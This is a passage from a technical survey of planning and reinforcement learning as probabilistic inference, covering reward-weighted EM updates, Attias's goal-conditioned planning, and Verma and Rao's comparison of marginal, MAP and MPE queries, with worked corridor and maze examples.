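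log J(π_new) ≥ F(q, π_new) ≥ F(q, π_old) = log J(π_old).

A network of independent switches usually cannot reproduce q exactly. In the M step, the best fit gives each switch its probability of being closed under q, which is the fraction of the total reinforcement that arrived while the switch was closed. The M step is therefore Hinton's procedure. The chain of inequalities does not require a small step, so the guarantee also covers large steps. But it assumes exact averages, which a finite batch of trials only approximates.

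Peters and Schaal generalised the framework to robot control in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007), where the M step becomes a regression that weights each trial by its reward. Toussaint and Storkey had already extended the approach to many time steps, using one binary reward at a random final time.

### Two actions, updated repeatedly

If two actions have expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 and start with equal probabilities, the first update multiplies each probability by its action's reward, giving 0.4 and 0.2, and divides by their sum. This raises the better action's probability from 0.50 to 0.67, and the next three updates raise it to 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94. Its odds double with each update because its reward is twice the other's. The expected reward rises from 0.60 to 0.67, 0.72, 0.76 and 0.78. The bound guarantees an expected reward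 of only 0.635 after the first update.

After n updates, an action's probability is proportional to π₀(a) × r(a)ⁿ, where π₀ is the starting policy. This is also the posterior for someone who has seen the same unknown action succeed n times in a row. Repeated updates strengthen the weak preference produced by a single update. In Cooper's medical example, given the finding, Action 1 has a probability of 0.57 after one update and 0.94 after ten.

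Repeating the update also reduces the prior's influence, which is permanent only where the prior is exactly zero. For the robot that habitually went right first, one round of conditioning still left the plan that crosses the ice more probable. If each plan counts as one action, the second update makes the safer plan more probable, at 0.52.

The learner converges on the best action because the posterior changes whenever the policy does. Sabes and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning by Probability Matching*, proposed instead to match a network's output probabilities to a distribution derived from the reward signal. If that distribution were proportional to the two rewards, learning would stop when the probability of the better action reached 0.67.

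How much an update gains depends on how much the rewards vary. Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, showed that an exact reward-weighted step multiplies the expected return by

1 + variance / mean².

In the example, the rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04, so the factor is 1.11. When a policy almost always takes the same action, the rewards hardly vary, and learning stalls whether the action is good or bad.

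Steady improvement does not guarantee that the method reaches the best policy, and for years nobody had shown when it does. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved that the method does so if all rewards are positive, every action starts with a positive probability, and the policy can take any form. With finitely many states and actions, the shortfall shrinks at least geometrically. In their example with two actions that earn rewards of 2 and 1, each update eventually halves it. With a continuous range of actions, progress can be much slower because many actions are nearly as good as the best one. For example, if the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1 and action a earns a reward of 1 + a, a uniform starting policy has an expected reward of 1.5. Ten updates raise it to 1.83 and a hundred to 1.98.

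Independent switches do not meet the last of these conditions. Suppose two switches earn 1 when both are closed, 0.8 when both are open and nothing otherwise, and each starts with a probability of 0.3 of being closed. The update lowers both probabilities to 0.19 and raises the expected reward from 0.48 to 0.56. Further updates move the policy towards leaving both switches open, which earns 0.8. A policy with a separate probability for each of the four combinations, starting from the same distribution, would favour closing both switches from the eighth update onwards.

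### The effect of a constant

As in Cooper's example, adding a positive constant to every reward keeps the ranking of the actions but brings their posteriors closer together. Over repeated updates the effect builds up:

| Expected rewards | Start | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates | 4 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
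| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entries are the probabilities of the better action. Subtracting 0.4 from the original rewards makes the policy converge in one update, while adding 1 makes learning much slower. In the formula from Ghosh and colleagues, adding a constant to the rewards changes the mean but not the variance, so the choice of zero determines how fast the policy changes. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive factor has no effect, because the factor cancels.

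It also determines which actions survive. An action with a reward of zero loses all its probability in one update and never regains it, because every later update multiplies by the old probability. This is safe with exact expected rewards in a one-step problem, provided that some other action earns more than zero, but it is not safe with sampled rewards. An action that succeeds 40% of the time has about a one in five chance of failing three times in a row, and a learner that had tried it only those three times would discard it permanently. Štrupl and colleagues kept rewards strictly positive in their main proof partly because zero rewards can remove actions in this way. They acknowledged that shifting rewards upwards can slow convergence, as Dayan and Hinton had also noticed.

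A designer who wants to remove negative rewards by adding a constant has to know how low rewards can go. Many later methods avoid this requirement by transforming rewards nonlinearly, often with an exponential. Peters and Schaal claimed that a class of increasing transformations would leave the best policy unchanged, but Štrupl and colleagues found a counterexample. In it, one action always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0, so the first is better on average. Replacing each reward r with 3ʳ gives the first action an average of 3 and the second 11/3, so the update converges to the second action.

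### When the probability of reward is literal

Suppose the two actions are playing two slot machines, which pay 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4 and otherwise pay nothing. "The machine paid" is an observable event, r(a) is its probability, and J is the player's rate of winning. The posterior probability of each machine is its share of the winning plays, which can be counted from a record of the plays. If the player won 40 of 50 plays on the first machine and 20 of 50 on the second, the new probability of choosing the first would be 40/60.

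Hinton gave a similar example from genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by copying and selection. Selection keeps each candidate with a probability equal to its fitness. Kept candidates count as successes, with a reinforcement of 1, and discarded ones get 0. The relative payoff rule then gives each component's frequency among the kept candidates.

Suppose the first machine instead always pays 80 pence and the second always pays 40. The expected rewards in pounds and the update are the same as before, but the reward of 0.8 is no longer the probability of an event. The posterior "probability" of each machine is then a normalised weight, equal to the share of the money that came from it. Rewards of 80 and 40 would work just as well, because Jensen's inequality requires non-negative rewards but allows them to exceed 1.

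The distinction matters when someone shifts the rewards. Subtracting 0.4 from the fixed payments leaves 0.4 and 0, which are valid weights. On the machines that pay 1 or nothing, the same subtraction turns every win into 0.6 and every loss into −0.4. The expected rewards are again 0.4 and 0, so an exact update still works. The sampled version can break down, because −0.4 cannot be a probability. If the first machine wins 40 of its 50 plays and the second only 15, their shifted totals are 20 and −5, and the first machine's share of the combined total is 20/15, or about 1.33.

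### Successes that hardly ever happen

When the expected rewards are known exactly, the update works even if success is rare. If one action always succeeds, all the others always fail, and the starting policy picks the good one with probability 0.001, a single update raises that probability to 1. A learner that has to discover the rewards by trial has only about a 5% chance of picking the good action even once in 50 trials. If it never does, the total reward and the weight of every trial are zero, so the update would have to divide zero by zero. The learner also can't tell which failures came close, because they all earn the same reward of zero. The same problem arises when developers train a language model on its own checked answers.

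Vlassis and colleagues used a sampled form of EM, in which a robot runs its current controller and weights the recorded runs by reward. One of their simulated tasks gave a reward of 1 when the robot's position and velocity were close to zero, and 0 otherwise. Each round of EM used 50 runs. The researchers drew the initial controller settings at random from a region where the expected return was already appreciable. The experiment therefore compared how well two EM methods improve a controller that sometimes succeeds. It did not test whether either method could find a first success when started far outside that region.

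Graded rewards, such as a larger reward for ending nearer the target, give failed trials some weight. But the designer has to work them out separately for each task, and they may no longer be the probability of any real event. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps the binary reward and gives the policy its goal as an input. Its E step offers an interpretation of learning in hindsight, which treats a run that missed its intended goal as a successful example for the goal it did reach. This works because success means reaching a stated goal, so the record of a failed run also shows which other goal would have made it a success.

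## 2003: inferring actions from a goal state fixed as evidence

AI planning, which developed separately from decision analysis and neural networks, usually dealt with goals that a robot either reaches or misses. Classical planners searched for a sequence of actions that provably achieves the goal, which works only if every action has a known effect. Several planners in the 1990s did not rely on that assumption and instead calculated a plan's probability of success.

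### Buridan and Maxplan

Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, presented Buridan, a program that looks for a plan whose probability of reaching the goal is at least as high as a threshold set by the user. Buridan starts from an empty plan, calculates its probability of success and, if this is too low, changes the plan in a way that might raise it. In their example, a robot has to end up holding a block. Its gripper is dry with probability 0.7, and picking up the block works with probability 0.95 if the gripper is dry and 0.5 if it is wet. A single attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. This is below the threshold of 0.9, so Buridan adds a drying action that works with probability 0.8. The probability of success rises to 0.923, and the search stops.

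In the same model, a plan that tries to pick up the block twice without any drying also succeeds with probability 0.923. Buridan does not need to compare the two plans, because it accepts any plan above the threshold.

Maxplan, which Majercik and Littman published in 1998, looks for the best plan of a given length. It translates the problem into a logical formula that is true exactly when the plan reaches the goal. Some of the formula's variables stand for actions, which the planner chooses, and the others are random with known probabilities. Maxplan searches for the actions that make the formula most likely to be true.

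Both programs work with P(success | plan), as Cooper's procedure did, and neither enters success as evidence.

### Attias's model

In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) reversed the query, as Shachter and Peot had done for influence diagrams. He modeled states and actions together, treating actions as hidden variables with their own prior distributions. Planning then meant computing the posterior distribution over actions, given that the agent reaches the goal state within a specified number of steps. Attias wanted planners to be able to use existing inference techniques, and he concentrated on problems with discrete actions and states.

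Todorov's *Parallels between sensory and motor information processing* gives the example of someone who wants to grasp a coffee cup within one second. The motor system treats an imagined observation, a hand around the cup, as evidence and infers the muscle activations that brought it there. It needs only the first activation, because it can repeat the inference a moment later with slightly less time left. Many arm postures count as a grasp, so the imagined observation only partly determines the final state, and many sequences of activations could explain it.

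Verma and Rao described Attias's method as a way to find open-loop plans. Write s₁ for the starting state, a₁ to aₙ for the n actions and s₂ to sₙ₊₁ for the states that follow them. The joint distribution is

P(a₁, …, aₙ, s₂, …, sₙ₊₁ | s₁) = Πₜ P(aₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where the product runs over the n steps. The planner enters the goal state g as the value of sₙ₊₁ and sums out the states in between, which leaves

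P(a₁, …, aₙ | s₁, sₙ₊₁ = g) ∝ P(a₁) × … × P(aₙ) × P(sₙ₊₁ = g | s₁, a₁, …, aₙ).

The plan is the action sequence with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) action sequence. Verma and Rao reported that Attias's algorithm was efficient for this kind of model but did not extend easily to other networks, where finding the exact MAP sequence can be very hard.

### Working backwards from the goal

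A program can calculate the chance of reaching the goal by starting at the end. Let βₖ(s) be the probability that the agent finishes in the goal state if it is now in state s and has k actions left. With no actions left, β₀(s) is 1 for the goal and 0 for every other state. With k actions left,

βₖ(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × βₖ₋₁(s′),

where a is the next action in the plan and s′ is the state it leads to. If the plan is still unknown, the program also averages over the possible actions, weighting each by its prior probability.

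A robot starts in the left cell of a three-cell corridor, and its goal is the right cell. The action "right" moves the robot one cell with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it is, while "stay" does nothing. The goal is absorbing, meaning the robot cannot leave once it arrives. The table gives β for a robot that always chooses "right" and for one that chooses each action with probability 0.5. At the goal, β is always 1.

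| Actions left | Left cell, always "right" | Middle cell, always "right" | Left cell, random actions | Middle cell, random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.992 | 0.352 | 0.784 |

Each row is calculated from the one above it. For example, a robot in the left cell with three actions remaining moves to the middle with probability 0.8 and stays with probability 0.2, so its chance of reaching the goal is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.896.

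Toussaint and Storkey later counted the time left the same way, with a policy in place of the action prior. The row for two remaining actions is the same whether the episode has three steps or fifty, so one backward pass works for episodes of every length.

The approach requires inference over all combinations of states and actions, and Todorov objected that their number is prohibitive for a typical problem of muscle control. A maze has a few dozen cells, but an arm with seven joints, each described by one of ten angles and one of ten speeds, has 10¹⁴ states, not counting actions.

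### The posterior over plans

Over three steps, the robot in the corridor has eight possible action sequences. Right-right-right succeeds with probability 0.896. Each of the three sequences with two "rights" and one "stay" succeeds with probability 0.64, because both moves have to work. The other four cannot reach the goal.

If both actions are equally probable at every step, each sequence has a prior probability of 1/8. The probability of success is then (0.896 + 3 × 0.64)/8 = 0.352, the same value the table gives for random actions. The posterior probability is therefore about 0.32 for right-right-right, about 0.23 for each sequence with one "stay", and zero for the rest.

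A tester could check these figures by having the robot run each of the eight sequences 1,000 times. It should reach the goal in about 2,816 of the 8,000 runs, and about 896 of those successes should come from right-right-right. That sequence's posterior is its share of the successful runs. Successes can be counted here, unlike with Cooper's V = T, because the success event is the robot's presence in a particular cell at a particular time.

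Since the priors are equal, the sequence with the highest posterior is also the open-loop plan most likely to succeed. *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (2022) calls the use of this equivalence the "backward framework". The exact posterior over sequences is hard to calculate in large problems, so algorithms in this framework optimise different approximations to it.

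### The action prior as a cost

Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule shows how unequal priors can serve as a penalty for effort:

log P(plan | success) = log P(success | plan) + Σₜ log P(aₜ) + constant.

−log P(aₜ) therefore acts as a penalty for using an action. Suppose that moving drains the battery, so the designer gives "right" a prior of 0.4 and "stay" a prior of 0.6. Replacing a "stay" with a third "right" then raises the posterior only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In the corridor it multiplies it by 0.896/0.64 = 1.4, so the sequences with one "stay" have the highest posterior. The same is true for any prior on "right" below about 0.42.

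A designer can also make the prior of each action depend on the previous action. Verma and Rao noted that Attias's algorithm allows this, although they used uniform probabilities themselves. If the robot is equally likely to begin with either action and then repeats its previous action with probability 0.9, the sequences with two "rights" are no longer equally probable. Right-stay-right changes action twice, so its posterior probability is one ninth that of right-right-stay or stay-right-right, which each change only once. Such a prior suits a machine that wears out from starting and stopping.

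### Choosing the number of steps

The designer has to specify the number of steps before the inference begins. If it is too small, the posterior does not exist. With one step in the corridor no sequence reaches the goal, P(success) is zero and Bayes' rule divides by zero. More steps give the following results, with equal action priors:

| Steps | Best plan's chance of success | Best plan's posterior | Average chance over all plans |
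|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.973 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

The best plan, choosing "right" every time, becomes more reliable with each additional step. Its posterior probability still falls because the number of other sequences that can succeed grows much faster than its reliability.

In the corridor, the best first action is the same for every workable number of steps, but in other problems it can depend on that number. Suppose the robot can also jump from the left cell straight to the goal, which works with probability 0.7 and otherwise drops it into a pit it cannot escape. With two steps, jumping at once is better, because it reaches the goal with probability 0.70, compared with 0.64 for moving right twice. With three steps, choosing right every time is better, with probability 0.896. The designer's choice of two or three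 steps therefore determines whether the robot risks the pit, and the model provides no basis for that choice. Toussaint and Storkey objected that the designer has to fix the total time "ad hoc", and they made it random in their own model.

*Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) describes a program that predicts the result of each available action and uses a learned score to estimate how much more likely the goal becomes at each of several time horizons. The program selects the action and horizon with the largest improvement, observes the actual result and repeats the calculation. Another version averages over the horizons, so a gain at one can offset a loss at another.

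With a fixed number of steps, success can also mean either reaching the goal at some point or being there at the end. Attias wrote of reaching the goal within the specified number of steps, whereas Verma and Rao's formula uses the state after the last step as evidence. The two events coincide if the goal is absorbing. Suppose the corridor has a fourth cell beyond the goal and "right" can carry the robot into it. Right-right-right still takes the robot to the goal at some point in 89.6% of runs, but the robot ends there only if exactly two of the three moves work, which has a probability of 0.384. Each sequence with one "stay" still ends there with probability 0.64. Conditioning on the final state therefore favours those sequences, while conditioning on having visited the goal favours right-right-right.

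Verma and Rao treated the number of steps as an upper bound and included an action called "stayput". In their own variant of the method, they added a true-or-false variable for whether the agent is at the goal, and gave "stayput" a very high prior when the agent is there. Suppose the goal is one cell to the right and the agent has two steps. Moving and then waiting would otherwise have the same posterior as waiting and then moving, but the extra variable makes moving first much more probable.

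### A good explanation of an unlikely success

The posterior compares plans with one another, so it can look encouraging even when every plan is bad. Suppose the robot's motor works in only one run in a hundred, and otherwise the robot never moves. In the original corridor, the chance of success drops to 0.00896 for right-right-right and to 0.0064 for each sequence with one "stay". Their posteriors are still 0.32 and 0.23, because the robot can reach the goal only if the motor works, and the posterior therefore describes only those runs.

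If the program also reports P(success), a user can calculate the plan's own chance of success by dividing the posterior by the prior and multiplying by P(success). With a working motor, this chance is 0.318/0.125 × 0.352, or about 0.896. With the unreliable motor, it is a hundredth of that. A user who sees only the posterior, or only the recommended plan, has no warning that the chance is so low. Buridan, with its threshold of 0.9, would reject all of these plans.

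The faulty motor also shows how a penalty expressed as a prior differs from an ordinary one. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and each attempt to move carries a fixed penalty. With a working motor, a third "right" adds 0.256 to the chance of success, so it is worth making if the penalty is less than 0.256. With the faulty motor, the penalty must be less than 0.00256. Under the action prior, the motor's reliability does not affect the choice, because the third "right" multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 in both cases.

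### Outcomes without values, plans without feedback

In this model, a robot that ends in the middle cell has failed as completely as one that never moved. A designer who would accept several final states can enter the whole set as evidence, as in Todorov's example of the grasp, but cannot make one worth twice as much as another. The evidence also leaves out anything good or bad that happens on the way, such as driving through a puddle. An action prior can penalise moving, but not entering the puddle when the same open-loop plan may or may not lead the robot into it.

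Toussaint and Storkey also objected that the MAP action sequence does not maximise expected future reward. With uniform priors, it does so among fixed sequences if the only reward is 1 for being at the goal after the last step. With discounting, the two criteria can disagree. Right-right-stay and stay-right-right have the same posterior in the original corridor, but the first can arrive a step earlier. If arrival pays 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the first has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576 and the second 0.81 × 0.64 ≈ 0.518.

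Even the best fixed sequence can be much worse than a policy. In the corridor with a fourth cell, no fixed sequence ends at the goal with probability above 0.64. A robot that can see where it is would choose "right" until it reached the goal and then "stay", and would succeed with probability 0.896. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* explains that fixed sequences are not optimal when outcomes are random, because a later action could depend on how the earlier ones turned out.

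Verma and Rao measured how often fixed plans succeed in a maze of seven by seven cells. They computed the MAP plan from every possible starting cell to a single goal and averaged the plans' chances of success. The average was 0.633 when each unintended result of a move had a probability of 0.02, and 0.470 when that probability was 0.1. Attias had run a similar experiment, but Verma and Rao could not compare the results because he had not described the layout of his maze or the goal state.

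## 2005–2006: which posterior gives a good plan

Attias took his plan from the posterior over whole action sequences. In 2005, Verma and Rao also conditioned on a start state and a goal state, and compared his query with two others. A network conditioned on the goal has a single joint posterior over all its unknown variables, but a program can summarise that posterior in different ways, and the summaries can recommend different actions.

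### Three queries on one network

Suppose that a robot in state s₁ has n actions left and must then be at the goal g. The queries are:

- Marginal action: the a₁ that maximises P(a₁ | s₁, sₙ₊₁ = g).
- MAP action sequence: the a₁, …, aₙ that maximise P(a₁, …, aₙ | s₁, sₙ₊₁ = g).
- Most probable explanation (MPE): the a₁, …, aₙ and s₂, …, sₙ that maximise P(a₁, …, aₙ, s₂, …, sₙ | s₁, sₙ₊₁ = g).

The marginal query sums over the later actions and all the unknown states, while the MAP query sums over only the states. The MPE query sums over neither and returns one complete sequence of the robot's actions and the resulting states. Verma and Rao based the MPE query on the observation that people often picture a specific chain of events when they plan. The names have since changed, and Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku call the MAP query "marginal MAP" and the MPE query "MAP".

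The costs differ greatly. The backward pass from the goal gives the marginal action, as it did for random actions in Attias's model. For the MPE, the program replaces the sums in that pass with maxima:

mₖ(s) = max over a and s′ of P(a) × P(s′ | s, a) × mₖ₋₁(s′),

where m₀ is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. With 49 cells, five actions and 20 steps, either pass evaluates 20 × 49 × 5 × 49 terms, or about 240,000.

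The MAP query cannot use this shortcut, because in a fixed sequence the tenth action is the same in every cell the robot might have reached by then. The program therefore has to sum over the states before it maximises over the actions, and the table left after the sums has an entry for every action sequence. With five actions and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion entries.

A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to help much. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2004) proved that the MAP problem is NP-complete even on polytrees, networks where at most one path joins any two nodes. The proof uses a chain of states with one free variable feeding into each, the same shape as a planning network. One clause of a logical formula is picked at random, each free variable sets one of the formula's variables to true or false, and the state records whether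 the chosen clause is satisfied yet. The sequence of settings most likely to end in "satisfied" is the one that satisfies the most clauses, and finding it is a well-known hard problem. Verma and Rao said that a very similar proof covers action sequences. They concluded that Attias's fast algorithm must be approximate, because it relies on a factorisation that can be viewed as an approximation.

### The marginal action and random successors

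Verma and Rao showed with a small counterexample that the marginal action can be wrong. From the start state, action a₁ always takes the robot to state p₁, and action a₂ always takes it to p₂. In p₁, a₁ always reaches the goal, while a₂ takes the robot to a sink state that it cannot leave. In p₂, either action reaches the goal with probability β and otherwise leaves the robot where it is.

The robot has two steps and equal action priors. The posterior weight of each first action is the sum of the success probabilities for the two possible next actions, which is 1 + 0 = 1 for a₁ and β + β = 2β for a₂. If β is 0.8, the posterior probability of a₂ is 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62. A robot that therefore starts with a₂ succeeds 80% of the time, although a₁ followed by a₁ never fails. Choosing the first action by its marginal posterior gives the wrong action whenever β lies between 0.5 and 1.

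The posterior is correct for a robot that will choose its second action by coin toss, because such a robot should avoid p₁, where half its choices are fatal. Allowing more time makes the result worse. With three steps, the robot gets two attempts from p₂ and succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − β)², while the coin toss in p₁ still succeeds half the time. The marginal query now selects a₂ for any β above about 0.29.

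Shachter and Peot had already dealt with this problem in influence diagrams by solving the last decision first. If the program replaces the equal priors in p₁ with the rule "take a₁", the weights become 1 and β, and a₁ has the larger weight.

### MPE and the choice of outcomes

The MPE query gives the right answer in the counterexample, because the best continuation from p₁ has probability 1 and the best from p₂ has probability β. It can fail when an action has many possible outcomes. Suppose a robot can take a lift or a footbridge. The lift stops at one of ten floors at random, and from each floor any next action reaches the exit with probability 0.9. The footbridge holds with probability 0.2, and if it holds, any next action reaches the exit. If it breaks, the robot is stuck in a ditch.

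The lift succeeds with probability 0.9, but this is split across ten routes with probability 0.09 each. The footbridge has one route with probability 0.2, so the MPE plan is to cross it. The query maximises over the floor as well as the action, as if the robot could choose where the lift stops.

The MPE result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. If the network recorded only that the robot was "inside the building", the lift would count as one route with probability 0.9, and the MPE query would return it. The marginal and MAP queries give the same answer in both versions because they add up the probabilities of the floors.

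The forecasts behind the bad plan are accurate. In a thousand rides, the robot should reach the exit about 900 times, including about 90 times by way of each floor. The plan is bad because the MPE query ranks actions by the probability of the single most likely path to success, rather than the total probability of all successful paths.

For the same reason, a second chance to succeed does not raise a plan's MPE score. In the three-cell corridor of Attias's model, right-right-right can succeed by three routes, with probabilities 0.64, 0.128 and 0.128. Right-right-stay can succeed only by the first. The two plans get the same MPE score because they share the same most probable route, although right-right-right succeeds with probability 0.896 and right-right-stay with probability 0.64.

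Verma and Rao found a similar difference in their maze. When the robot had five steps to reach a goal three moves away, the MAP plan was to move down once and then right four times. The MPE plan was to move down once, right twice, and then wait for two steps. The MAP plan's extra moves to the right help if an earlier move fails, but Verma and Rao preferred the MPE plan for training a policy. An action in a MAP plan suits a robot that is unsure where its earlier moves have left it, and may be wrong for a robot that can see which cell it is in.

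### When a fixed sequence undervalues an action

With equal priors, the MAP sequence is the best fixed sequence, but its first action can be wrong for a robot that will be able to look around later. Suppose a robot can take a ferry or try a tunnel. The ferry lands it on the left or the right bank with equal probability. On the left bank only "right" reaches the exit, on the right bank only "left" does, and a wrong move is final. The tunnel is open with probability 0.6, and if it is open, any next action reaches the exit. The MAP sequence begins with the tunnel, because a fixed sequence that begins with the ferry succeeds only half the time. The ferry is better for a robot that can see where it has landed, because it can then always choose the correct move.

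The table gives each query's score for the first action, then the chance of success under the best policy. The equal priors are divided out of the scores. β is 0.8 in Verma and Rao's counterexample.

| First action | Marginal | MAP | MPE | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lift | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Footbridge | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
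| Ferry | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tunnel | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three queries choose the tunnel over the ferry. To fill in the last column, a program takes the maximum over actions and the average over outcomes at each step:

Vₖ(s) = max over a of Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′).

This pass evaluates exactly as many terms as the one for the MPE. If the robot can see its state, tractability is therefore no reason to prefer the MPE to the best policy, though it is a reason to prefer the MPE to the MAP sequence. Verma and Rao avoided such methods because they are specific to one network, whereas standard software can find the MPE in a network with extra nodes, such as noisy sensors.

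Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku later classed planning as its own type of inference, which differs from all three queries when outcomes are random. If each action has only one possible result, the MAP sequence, the MPE and the best policy all reach the same value. They tested the methods on 5,000 small random problems with an all-or-nothing reward at the last step. Exact MAP and MPE queries chose better actions than their new approximate planning algorithm when outcomes were nearly certain, but the new algorithm did best when outcomes were very random.

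They also built a problem like the ferry, in which an agent could give up some reward to change its surroundings so that quick reactions mattered less. A program that approximates the MAP query did this and earned 0.33, while the planning algorithm did not and earned 1. The first program replanned at each step, but it still valued its actions as if it would make no further observations.

### Success rates in the maze

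Verma and Rao also ran their seven-by-seven maze test with MPE plans. The table sets the average chance of success of these plans beside that of the MAP plans:

| Probability of each unintended result | MPE plan | MAP plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.619 | 0.633 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 0.470 |

At the lower noise level, a move from a cell with three possible unintended results works with probability 0.94, and five such moves in a row all work with probability 0.73. At the higher noise level, these probabilities fall to 0.7 and 0.17. An MPE plan that waits after the expected arrival time depends on every move working, while a MAP plan can use the spare steps to repeat moves that may have failed.

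Verma and Rao judged the two methods comparable at low noise and the MAP plan clearly better at high noise, though they thought a policy might be better than either at high noise. Their MAP plans came from Attias's algorithm, which they described a year later as only approximate. If so, exact MAP plans would do at least as well as those in the table.

### Three ways to carry out a plan

A robot that can see its cell does not have to follow a plan blindly. Verma and Rao compared three strategies:

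- Plan-and-Execute runs the whole MPE plan, then makes a new one if the robot has not reached the goal.
- Greedy takes the marginal action, looks at the new cell and calculates again.
- Execute-and-Verify follows the MPE plan as long as each new cell matches the one in the plan, and replans from the actual cell when it does not.

They measured the average number of steps to a fixed goal over 500 runs from random starting cells. As the noise increased, this average grew moderately for Greedy and Execute-and-Verify, but exponentially for Plan-and-Execute, which needs every move in a plan to work. They also wrote that Greedy and Plan-and-Execute gave identical results, which contradicts the rest of their account. They probably meant Greedy and Execute-and-Verify, since both amounted to following the shortest path in this maze.

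In the corridor, replanning recovers everything the MPE plan loses. The robot plans to go right twice and then wait. If the first move fails, it replans with two steps left, and if the second fails, it uses the third step to try again. Its chance of success is 0.896, the same as for right-right-right, because here it can always repeat a failed move.

Replanning cannot help a robot that has stepped onto the footbridge, because the robot can no longer reach the lift by the time the bridge breaks. Replanning works well only where the plan's first action is good or mistakes can be corrected.

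Verma and Rao also used executed plans to learn a policy in a maze whose transition probabilities the agent did not know. In each trial the agent drew a start and a goal at random, then either acted at random or followed the MPE plan for its current model of the maze. The agent used every trial to improve the model, but built its policy only from action counts in trials that reached the goal. The chance of acting at random started at 1 and shrank by 2% per trial, to about 0.13 after a hundred trials.

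Counting only successful trials is a way of conditioning on success, using recorded successes instead of an imagined observation. If all the trials had been random, the counts would have estimated the marginal posterior and led to the same mistakes. Instead, most later successes came from MPE plans. The learned policy eventually matched the optimal one in every cell for all three goals, but only after the model had become accurate, because the early plans rarely reached the goal.

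### Robots that cannot see where they are

Verma and Rao were mainly interested in robots with unreliable sensors. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends an MDP with a sensor reading at each step, whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. For example, a robot with a laser range finder may get the same reading in two similar corridors. The MPE query fixes the goal and all past actions and readings as evidence, and finds the most probable combination of past and future states, future actions and future readings. If the next reading matches the predicted one, the robot continues with its plan, and otherwise it replans.

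They tested this on two standard simulated office floors, Hallway with 57 states and Hallway2 with 89. Each test consisted of 251 runs from random locations, with at most 251 steps per run. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal:

| | Q-MDP | PBVI | HSVI | MPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 47.4 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Hallway2 | 25.9 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Q-MDP is a weak baseline. As *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* explains, it accounts for uncertainty about the present state but assumes that the robot will know its state exactly from the next step onwards. It therefore assigns no value to gathering information over several steps. According to *QMDP-Net* (2017), Hallway2 was designed specifically to expose this weakness.

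The comparison with PBVI and HSVI, two specialised POMDP solvers, is more informative, but the success rates differ little. Two of the methods scored 100%, and PBVI's 98% on Hallway2 means about five failures. The percentages also don't measure speed, so a robot that arrives on its 250th step scores as well as one that arrives on its tenth. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2004) designed HSVI to maximise discounted reward, with a proven bound on how far its policy falls short of the best. On Hallway2 the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere (*Improving Training Result of Partially Observable Markov Decision Process by Filtering Beliefs*, 2021), so discounting makes early arrival worth more. When Verma and Rao added reward nodes to their network and compared average rewards, MPE, PBVI and HSVI were within 0.02 of one another on both floors.

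These results show that MPE with replanning can navigate a large floor with ambiguous sensors, but not that it will stop to gather information when it should. Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms that look alike, with probability 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The exit is the left door in the first room and the right door in the second, and the wrong door leads to a staircase that the robot falls down. A sign on the wall shows which room it is, but reading it takes a time step.

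If the robot reads the sign first, it always escapes. But the most probable sequence of events is that the robot is in the first room and goes left. This has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the robot reads the sign, because in that sequence the sign only confirms that it is in the first room. The MPE query therefore ranks reading the sign no higher than waiting for a step. Like Q-MDP, it cannot plan an action just to gather information, although it makes good use of any information that arrives.

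### Inferring a teacher's goal

Planning treats the goal as evidence and the actions as unknown. In *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models*, Verma and Rao reversed these roles. They added a node for the goal, whose value influences every action, and entered observations of a teacher's movements as evidence. The program computes P(g | o₁, …, oₜ), the probability of each goal given the observations so far, using the policy it has learned for itself to model how the teacher would act for each goal.

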